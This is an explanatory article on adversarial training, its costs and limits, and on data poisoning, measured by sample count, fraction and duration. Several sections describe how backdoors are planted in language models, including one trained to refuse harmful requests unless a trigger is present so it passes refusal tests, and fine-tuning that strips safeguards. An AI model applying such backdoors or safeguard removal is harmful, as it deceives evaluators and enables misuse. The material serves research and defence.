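# Adversarial training and how long its protection lasts under sustained poisoning

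## Worst-case inputs, poisoned training data and how each is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. Developers search for the inputs on which the network does worst, train it on those inputs with the correct answers, and repeat the search as the network changes. It is the main kind of hardening, which is any training meant to make a model resist attack. Researchers developed it on image classifiers and have since applied it to game-playing systems and language models. The method assumes that the developer controls the training. An attacker who slips corrupted examples into the training data, or who obtains the finished model and trains it further, changes the same parameters that the protection depends on.

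Those parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, from which a network computes its output. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the output on an example is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would increase the loss. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient and moves every parameter slightly the other way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; x, y), where θ is the parameters, x the inputs, y the right answers, L the loss and η the size of the move. Each update is called a gradient step, and training consists of many of them. The procedure doesn't check whether an example has been tampered with, so a corrupted batch moves the parameters as readily as a good one.

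### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training

An adversarial example is an input changed, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision system misread it, while a human driver still recognizes the sign. The attack changes only the input and leaves the model's parameters as they were.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which a model learns. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt the examples its spam filter learned from, so that later malicious mail would get through.

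Both cases, and the definitions of attacks used below, come from the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. It sorts attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. On November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft of a new edition (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions through software. The draft builds on the 2025 edition, sorts attacks by the same criteria and is open for comment until December 18.

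### Measuring resistance to altered inputs

An attacker who can change an input without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing one road sign with another. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make. If the attacker adds δ to an image x, then ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm used to measure δ matters as much as the value of ε. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm limits the overall length of the change, and the ℓ0 norm limits how many pixels change. With ε = 8 under the ℓ∞ norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than 8 levels.

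Text fits this scheme badly, because words have no small continuous changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a forbidden term in plain text but answered when the term was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters, though the meaning was identical. For language models, it is more natural to define the limit by what the attacker may write and where. In prompt injection, for instance, the attacker places text in the model's input, perhaps on a web page that the model will read, to make it follow instructions it should not.

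Real attackers who manipulate images don't necessarily keep their changes within a bound ε. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. A guarantee up to some ε is useful, but it applies to a well-defined laboratory opponent rather than to all attackers.

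Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unmodified test images right. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs it gets right, is 90%. If an attack within the budget then makes 400 of those 900 answers wrong, the classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still gets right under a specified attack, is 50%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its goal, so interpreting it requires knowing which cases were counted. Here it could be 44% (400 of the 900 images classified correctly before the attack) or 50% (all images classified wrongly under attack, including the 100 that were already wrong).

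Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. A weak attack inflates the figure, and researchers have a poor record of avoiding this. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one team circumvented 13 published defences by designing an attack against each, and how another bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. An adaptive attack is one designed or trained against the particular defence it faces, and a defence tested only against off-the-shelf attacks has not been properly tested. A held-out attack is one that developers exclude from training and use only afterwards, to check whether the hardening carries over to new attacks.

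The NIST taxonomy lists adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have held up. The others are randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most likely answer, and formal verification, which proves properties of the network mathematically. Adversarial training requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Its objective combines an inner search for the worst input with an outer correction of the parameters. For language models, a second network, the attacker model, often performs the inner search by writing attacks for the defender model to learn to resist. A curriculum, which is a rule for selecting and ordering training samples, can then favour harder or easier ones.

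### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because ordinary accuracy drops.

Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice because it barely changes average accuracy. The attacker wants the wrong answer on only one input or a handful. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert a few examples with the wrong label, which the model then learns. Without that control, the attacker has to alter the examples themselves while leaving their labels correct, which is called clean-label poisoning.

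A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. The first such attack, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker must be able to poison the training data and later present the model with an input containing the trigger.

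A backdoored model behaves normally most of the time, so one number can't describe its behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to switch from English to German at a trigger. They used three measures, all of which a careful attacker wants to be high. Attack success rate was the share of outputs that switched when the trigger was present. Clean accuracy was the share that did not switch when it was absent, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Near-trigger accuracy was the share that did not switch on a similar phrase.

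Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained model on harmful examples, which can undo its refusals. NIST calls the removal of refusals or other built-in safeguards by further training "fine-tuning circumvention", and its 2025 taxonomy groups it with attacks that enable misuse rather than with poisoning. The distinction makes sense for security purposes, because nobody has deceived the person doing the training. But both change the model's parameters through gradient steps on data that someone chose in order to do damage, so both raise the same questions about quantity and duration.

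### When the poison meets the hardening

Companies often build on models that others have trained, so a developer may be applying adversarial training to a model that already contains a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that persist through later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Backdoors can survive adversarial training because it corrects the failures that its search finds, and a good trigger is one that nobody would think to search for.

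Poisoned examples can also be mixed into the data used to harden a model. Souly and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing the trigger with a harmful answer. For each of these, they included a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They also added varying amounts of ordinary instruction data. The trained model refused harmful requests without the trigger and complied with those that contained it, so it would have passed a refusal test that left the trigger out.

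Attackers can mix poisoned data into training more than once. Sustained poisoning is poisoning that continues over many training steps or many rounds of retraining. The Gmail filter kept updating on new mail, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations until the company took it down within a day. In both cases the attackers started after release and relied on the systems continuing to learn. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how long it continues. In federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model, most backdoors fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly.

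Finally, the attack may come after the hardening is complete. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, because its developer has published the parameters. The developer cannot filter the attacker's data or repair the damage in a later round, and can only make the attack require more resources. The relevant measure is then the attack budget, meaning how much data, computation or training time the attacker uses.

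### Four ways to count poison

An imaginary spam filter retrains every night on the day's 100,000 messages, in batches of 1,000, and a spammer plants 50 poisoned messages a day for thirty days. The poisoning can be measured as a fraction of the data (0.05%), a number of samples (1,500), a number of training steps that include poison (about 1,200), or elapsed time (thirty days). The step count assumes the poisoned messages are distributed at random, so that about 40 of each night's 100 batches contain at least one. If the service grows tenfold and the spammer changes nothing, the fraction falls to 0.005%, while the number of samples and the number of days stay the same.

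Poisoning has usually been measured as a fraction of the training data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that degraded a medical language model's output by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training tokens, the word fragments that such models read. That fraction is 120,000 tokens in a training set of 12 billion, but 2.6 million in one of 260 billion, which is much more work for an attacker.

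Souly and colleagues found that the success of one poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their fraction of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each document was the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although they made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

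The amount of clean data can still matter. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. In the simplest case, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images and a set of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

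They propose that the poisoned images alone leave it unclear whether the digit or the patch determines the label 7, and that the clean images make it clear that the patch does. In a language-model version with 30,000 training examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the data was poisoned and absent when all of it was. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added, which is consistent with the failure of the hundred documents. The two results are probably compatible, since every model in the 250-document experiment was trained on plenty of clean text for contrast.

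In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples per batch and found that denser batches needed more poisoned samples in total for the same effect. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. 160 poisoned samples influence 160 steps at one per batch, but only ten steps at sixteen per batch. When the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps after planting the language-switching backdoor, its success rate slowly declined, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

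*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures an attack by its earliness, how long in advance it began, and its duration, how long it lasted. The number of poisoned samples is a poor measure of the attacker's effort where extra samples are easy to produce, as with spam, but an attacker can't insert data into the past. A learner f is robust up to a duration τ if, for every attack lasting no longer than τ, f((D_clean \ D_remove) ∪ D_insert, x₀) = y₀. This means that the model trained on the altered data still gives the answer y₀ on the test input x₀, no matter which samples, or how many, the attacker removes and inserts in that time.

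Poisoning studies use different measures from this list, so their results cannot be compared directly. For example, there is no sound way to say whether 250 documents in a pretraining corpus, 30% of a fine-tuning set or a month of spam is the largest attack. Converting one measure into another requires the dataset size, batch size, number of passes over the data and retraining schedule. Even then, the outcomes may differ in kind, since one attack may make a model produce gibberish while another makes it stop refusing harmful requests.

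## How adversarial training finds worst-case samples and learns from them

Adversarial training is an ordinary training loop with a search for worst-case inputs inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of this loop as a formula that most later work has kept:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximum, the attacker takes an input x with the right answer y and looks for the change δ, no larger than the perturbation budget ε, that makes the loss L as large as possible. E is the average of that worst-case loss over the data D. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible.

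If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no change within the budget can make the network get that image wrong. But nobody can compute this worst-case loss exactly for a large network, so the protection depends on how closely the search approximates it. The formula also takes the pairs (x, y) as given, an assumption that poisoning breaks.

### A classifier small enough to attack by hand

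The worst-case input for a linear classifier can be calculated directly. Suppose a classifier multiplies two input numbers by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results, and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. The input (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε should lower the first by ε and raise the second by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. If ε = 0.5, the input becomes (0.5, 1) and the score falls to zero, so the label flips.

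If the weights are (1, 0) instead, the same input scores only 1, but changing the second number no longer affects the score, so the attacker can reduce the score by at most ε. The label flips only at ε = 1. This classifier tolerates twice the change despite its lower score, because the tolerance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1.5/3 for the first classifier and 1/1 for this one.

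Training on the worst case pushes the weights in this direction. Suppose the right answer is "positive" and the developer updates the weights (2, −1) once, using the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a step size of 1. An update on the clean input gives weights of about (2.18, −0.91), and the label then flips at ε = 0.56. An update on the worst-case input (0.5, 1) gives (2.25, −0.5), and the label then flips at about 0.73. The second number in the worst-case input is large and lowers the score, so the update halves its weight, from −1 to −0.5.

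In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can fool large networks. The attacker's effect on the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of inputs. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. If their weights averaged 0.1 in size, an attacker could shift the score by about 307ε without visibly changing any pixel. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances because designers choose components that are easy to train.

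### One gradient step or many

That argument led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs very little computation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the parameters as in ordinary training. It then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). This finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier but only approximates it for a neural network.

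Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. They then trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, generating new attacks as the network changed, and the error fell to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of the attacked images wrong, so matching the size of the attack's changes did very little without also matching their direction.

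FGSM takes a single large step, so it can miss the worst point if the loss curves within the budget. Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples showed no robustness to an attack that takes several smaller steps. FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can learn to handle only those. With a small ε, the loss is closer to linear, so the two attacks find similar examples and FGSM is reasonable to train on.

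Their alternative was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM idea in small steps and corrects the result after each one. A single training step then goes as follows, with the search settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a clean image and its label, and add a small random change within the budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255.
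2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the image back inside the budget. A pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if the last move took it to 109, it goes back to 108.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the parameters on the altered image, with the original label, and update: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; x + δ, y).

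In practice the program does this for a whole batch of images at once. It then runs a new search for the next batch against the updated network, so the examples target the network's current defences.

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst-case change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is found exactly. Real networks meet neither condition, so the justification is mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

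### How close the search comes to the worst case

A network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD might get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches reached peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find examples with much higher loss than PGD does.

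Taking more steps strengthens the attack considerably at first. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step search, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Further steps add little. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) attacked one of their networks with 20 steps and then with 1,000, and robust accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, tends to give robust accuracies about one point lower than the 40-step PGD attack that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their scaling measurements. For small changes to images, PGD therefore seems to come close to the worst case that anyone knows how to find, but these results don't rule out worse examples that no attack has found.

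A network's size also limits what it can learn from these examples. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though the same networks learned to classify well from clean images. Separating the whole neighbourhood around each image takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating the images themselves.

The protection also depends on the perturbation budget, ε, used in training. An MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 kept its accuracy up to that value and lost it sharply soon after. Training at one ε also does not guarantee protection against other types of changes, such as those measured under another norm.

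### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

Every step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with a ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and Zhang and colleagues gave a typical slowdown of more than ten times. The search adds computation only during training. The finished network runs no slower than an ordinary one of the same size, though it may have to be larger.

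The loss of accuracy on clean inputs is permanent. The two-number classifier shows how this loss can arise. Suppose the input (−0.1, −0.6) should be labeled positive. The weights (2, −1) give it a score of 0.4, which is correct. The more robust weights (1, 0) ignore the second number and give −0.1, which is wrong. The second number carried useful information, but relying on it gave the attacker another way to change the score.

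Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two parts. Either the network was already wrong on the clean input, or it was right but the input lay within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker could push it across. For a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, the parts are 10% and 40%. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_‖x′−x‖≤ε L(f(x), f(x′))

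Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean input and f(x′) is its output on an altered one. The first term rewards the right answer on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, which pushes the boundary away from the data. For the second term, the method looks for the altered input whose output differs most from the clean output. This doesn't require a label, so the second term can also use unlabelled images.

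The factor 1/λ sets the balance between robust and clean accuracy. As it rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only another 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points.

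*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes several training methods with one loss formula: clean loss + β × (adversarial loss − clean loss). Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, 1 gives PGD training, and 1/2 gives an equal mix of the two. The paper's own method avoids choosing a single β by training separate copies of a network on clean and on adversarial images and periodically averaging their parameters.

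Papers on robustness usually compare a new robust network with older robust ones, which hides how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches of design. The averages are rough because about half of the comparisons across the benchmark used an approximate match, but the loss of accuracy is fairly clear, since only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

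Some of this loss of accuracy on clean data may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which points lie along a line and the correct label switches every ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can make it wrong every time because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked. The example depends on differently labelled points lying within ε of each other, and it doesn't show how often real images do. Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, it lowered the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

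A recent experiment suggests that the usual method loses some accuracy unnecessarily. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that their network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the normal perturbation budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy and could improve clean accuracy, whereas weakening the attacks on the remaining images substantially reduced robustness. They think full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary complicate the boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. Researchers still disagree about how to treat such images and, more broadly, about choosing training samples by difficulty.

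### Robust accuracy can fall as training continues

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the loss on attacked training images kept falling while accuracy on attacked test images peaked and then declined. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images tends to keep improving, so developers usually train large networks for as long as their budget allows.

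On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Clean accuracy stays stable during this decline, so a developer has to keep attacking held-out images throughout training to notice it.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the version of the network that performed best. Plain PGD training stopped at the right moment reached 56.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had looked like a clear advance on PGD. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy dropped to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all of the recent gains from new algorithms. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which slightly inflates the peak figures, but that can hardly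 explain a drop of eight points on CIFAR-10, let alone 23 on ImageNet.

Rice and colleagues also tried smoother schedules, penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these alone did better than early stopping. The exception was adding unlabelled images, which sometimes produced a more robust network, though the results fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. Training longer on the same images therefore doesn't provide the same benefit as adding more images.

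### Where image robustness stands in 2026

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now add millions of synthetic ones from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The extra images make longer training useful again. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects figures showing that doubling the length of training with a million synthetic images raised robust accuracy slightly, from 63.35% to 63.96%.

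As the diffusion model removes noise, it computes internal representations, lists of numbers that encode what is in the image. Huang and colleagues also use these in adversarial training, adding a term that rewards the classifier for forming similar representations of the attacked images. With 20 million synthetic images and a network called WRN-28-10, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.31% to 67.86%. The gain is small but well outside the variation between their repeated runs, and clean accuracy rose too. The method helped a similar network more without synthetic images, raising robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% and clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%.

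The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. The networks and training length differ between rows, so the data alone do not explain the differences in results.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| 1 million synthetic images | WRN-28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% | Huang and colleagues |
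| 20 million synthetic images | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| The same, plus diffusion representations | WRN-28-10 | 93.2% | 67.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| 50 million synthetic images, plus diffusion representations | ViT-B/2 | 95.1% | 72.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| 500 million samples, mostly synthetic | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| MeanSparse, a method applied after training | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |

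The last row is the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, as Bunzel recorded it in July 2026. The newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The top ImageNet entry had 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, with half the budget (4 levels per pixel). Huang and colleagues' method raised one ImageNet network from 54.34% to 56.42%, still below the top entry.

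These figures depend heavily on the size of the attack. The WRN-28-10 network got 67.3% of images right under changes of up to 8 levels, and 88.4% when Huang and colleagues limited the changes to 2 levels.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

To see whether scale alone would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network (N) and the number of images (D):

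L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get. Both B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fit suggested that earlier record networks were too large for the amount of data they had seen. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network with the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

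Scale also helps networks without adversarial training, at least against less precisely targeted changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models on images with patterned masks, altered styles and other visible changes. The attack success rate, here the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, fell by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The first figure may overstate the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. These attacks do not limit the size of the change or use the network's gradients, so the results are not comparable with those under AutoAttack.

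Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts that robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The forecast extends a curve from networks at around 70% to a level that no network has approached, so the exact plateau is uncertain. It also assumes current methods, and a more efficient one could reduce the computation needed.

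The plateau exists partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images, and three members of the team tried to classify those images themselves. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Some attacked images no longer showed anything clear, and others plainly showed an object of the wrong class.

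Three colleagues are a very small sample, so the match with the plateau could be partly luck. But if even a few per cent of the attacked images no longer fit their labels, perfect robust accuracy at this budget is the wrong target. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, using its own answers and those of the language model GPT-4. With those images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%, leaving a 17-point gap that isn't due to mislabelled images.

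## Choosing which hard samples to train on, and in what order

Basic adversarial training attacks every training image at full strength from the first gradient step, and this can fail completely. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, trained a small network on the MNIST digits with ε = 0.45, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network gave the same output for every image and scored 11.2%, about as good as guessing. No combination of optimiser, learning rate and random seed made basic adversarial training work at ε = 0.35 or above. A network that started on easier samples reached 58.5% robust accuracy at ε = 0.45, so the task was possible.

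Their explanation is that a large budget can make the loss too rough for gradient steps to follow. If L_ε is the worst-case loss within the budget, then for any two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂:

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

The constants A and B limit how fast the ordinary gradient changes with the parameters and the input, respectively. Without an attack, ε is zero, so a small update can change the gradient only slightly. A small update during an attack may make a different altered image the worst one, and the gradient can then jump by up to 2εB. The formula is a loose upper bound, so it allows for rough surfaces at large ε but doesn't prove that they occur.

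### Raising the difficulty in stages

An early response was to strengthen the attack gradually. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Liu and Song (2018) divided training into lessons by the number of steps in the PGD attack. Lesson 0 used clean images, lesson 1 used a one-step attack, and each later lesson added a step, up to seven on CIFAR-10. After each pass over the data, they tested the network on held-out images against every attack up to the current lesson. If accuracy had not improved for ten passes, they restored the best version of the network and moved to the next lesson.

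The full method also mixed weaker attacks into each batch and rounded every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. Cai and colleagues reported that it reached 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging of several attacks, compared with 46.2% for plain adversarial training. Only the versions with rounding beat plain training. The curriculum alone reached 41.4%, and adding the mixed batches reduced this to 1.2%, because the network resisted attacks of up to seven steps but failed against longer ones.

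Rounding is a doubtful source of robustness. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so an attacker learns little from the gradient even where adversarial examples exist. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the method has this problem, called gradient obfuscation. The 69.3% is also implausibly high for 2018, since the best recent result without synthetic images in the previous section's table was 55.3%.

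Sitawarin and colleagues controlled difficulty differently, by stopping the search early. They measured an altered image's difficulty as the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class, minus the probability it gives to the right one. If the network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3 for a picture of a cat, the difficulty is −0.3. An image with difficulty 0 is on the decision boundary, and one with difficulty near 1 has nearly all its probability on a wrong class. The search stops changing an image once its difficulty passes a cap, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end the cap has no effect, so the method is the same as plain adversarial training.

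The curriculum mainly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the usual budget of 8 brightness levels, a smaller network gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.7 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while a larger one gained about a point or less on each. The gains were much larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16 levels. Clean accuracy rose from 49.1% to 72.2% and robust accuracy from 28.0% to 31.3%. A curriculum therefore seems most useful when plain training nearly fails.

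*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the original staged method with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found no gain in robustness. The staged method raised clean accuracy from 71.0% to 73.0% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.7% to 34.6%. The loss is small, and the paper's figures for plain training vary by half a point between tables. Both methods also scored well below what others get from plain training, so the comparison is weak evidence about carefully tuned networks. It is still evidence against the 23-point advantage that Cai and colleagues reported.

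Wang and colleagues' alternative has just two stages, 20 passes over clean images followed by 80 of ordinary adversarial training. Compared with 100 adversarial passes, it raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and kept robust accuracy at 36.2%. It also took 17% less time, since a clean pass lasted 19 seconds and an adversarial one 124. The network still needs most of its training on full-strength attacks, because making half of the passes clean reduced robust accuracy by more than three points.

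### Forgetting earlier attacks

Training in stages can also make a network lose its resistance to attacks from earlier lessons. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, one of Cai and colleagues' networks reached almost 100% accuracy against six-step attacks after lesson 7. By lesson 9, its accuracy against the same attacks had fallen below 10%, although those attacks were nominally weaker than the ones it was then training on. The network may have learned the peculiarities of each lesson's altered images instead of a general resistance to changes of that size.

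The mixed batches were a response to this forgetting, and they worked against the attacks used in training. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained at one attack strength resisted attacks of that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger ones. Agents trained on randomly chosen strengths were robust over a wider range.

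Forgetting is harder to avoid when the attacks are of different types. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied 21 types of attack in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, including changes limited by three different norms and visible effects such as fog, blur and snow. When they fine-tuned a robust network on one type after another, the losses in robust accuracy outweighed the gains. Training on norm-limited attacks made the network more robust to most visible effects, but training on most visible effects made it less robust to norm-limited attacks.

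They also derived a limit on how far training on one attack can move the parameters before the average loss over two attacks may rise:

‖Δθ‖ < 2‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ

Δθ is the change in the parameters, R is the average worst-case loss over the two attacks, and λ is the greatest curvature of R at that point. ψ is the angle between the gradient of R and the gradient for the attack in use. If the two gradients point the same way, cos ψ is 1 and the parameters can safely move relatively far, but the safe distance shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The result is an approximation for small updates, but it suggests switching between attacks often, before any one of them moves the parameters too far.

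The developer could train on all 21 attacks at every step, but that takes about twenty times as much computation as using one. Wang and colleagues instead treated the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler choosing among slot machines has to balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. In their method the machines are attack types, and the reward combines how quickly the loss on that attack has been falling with how training on it has affected the others.

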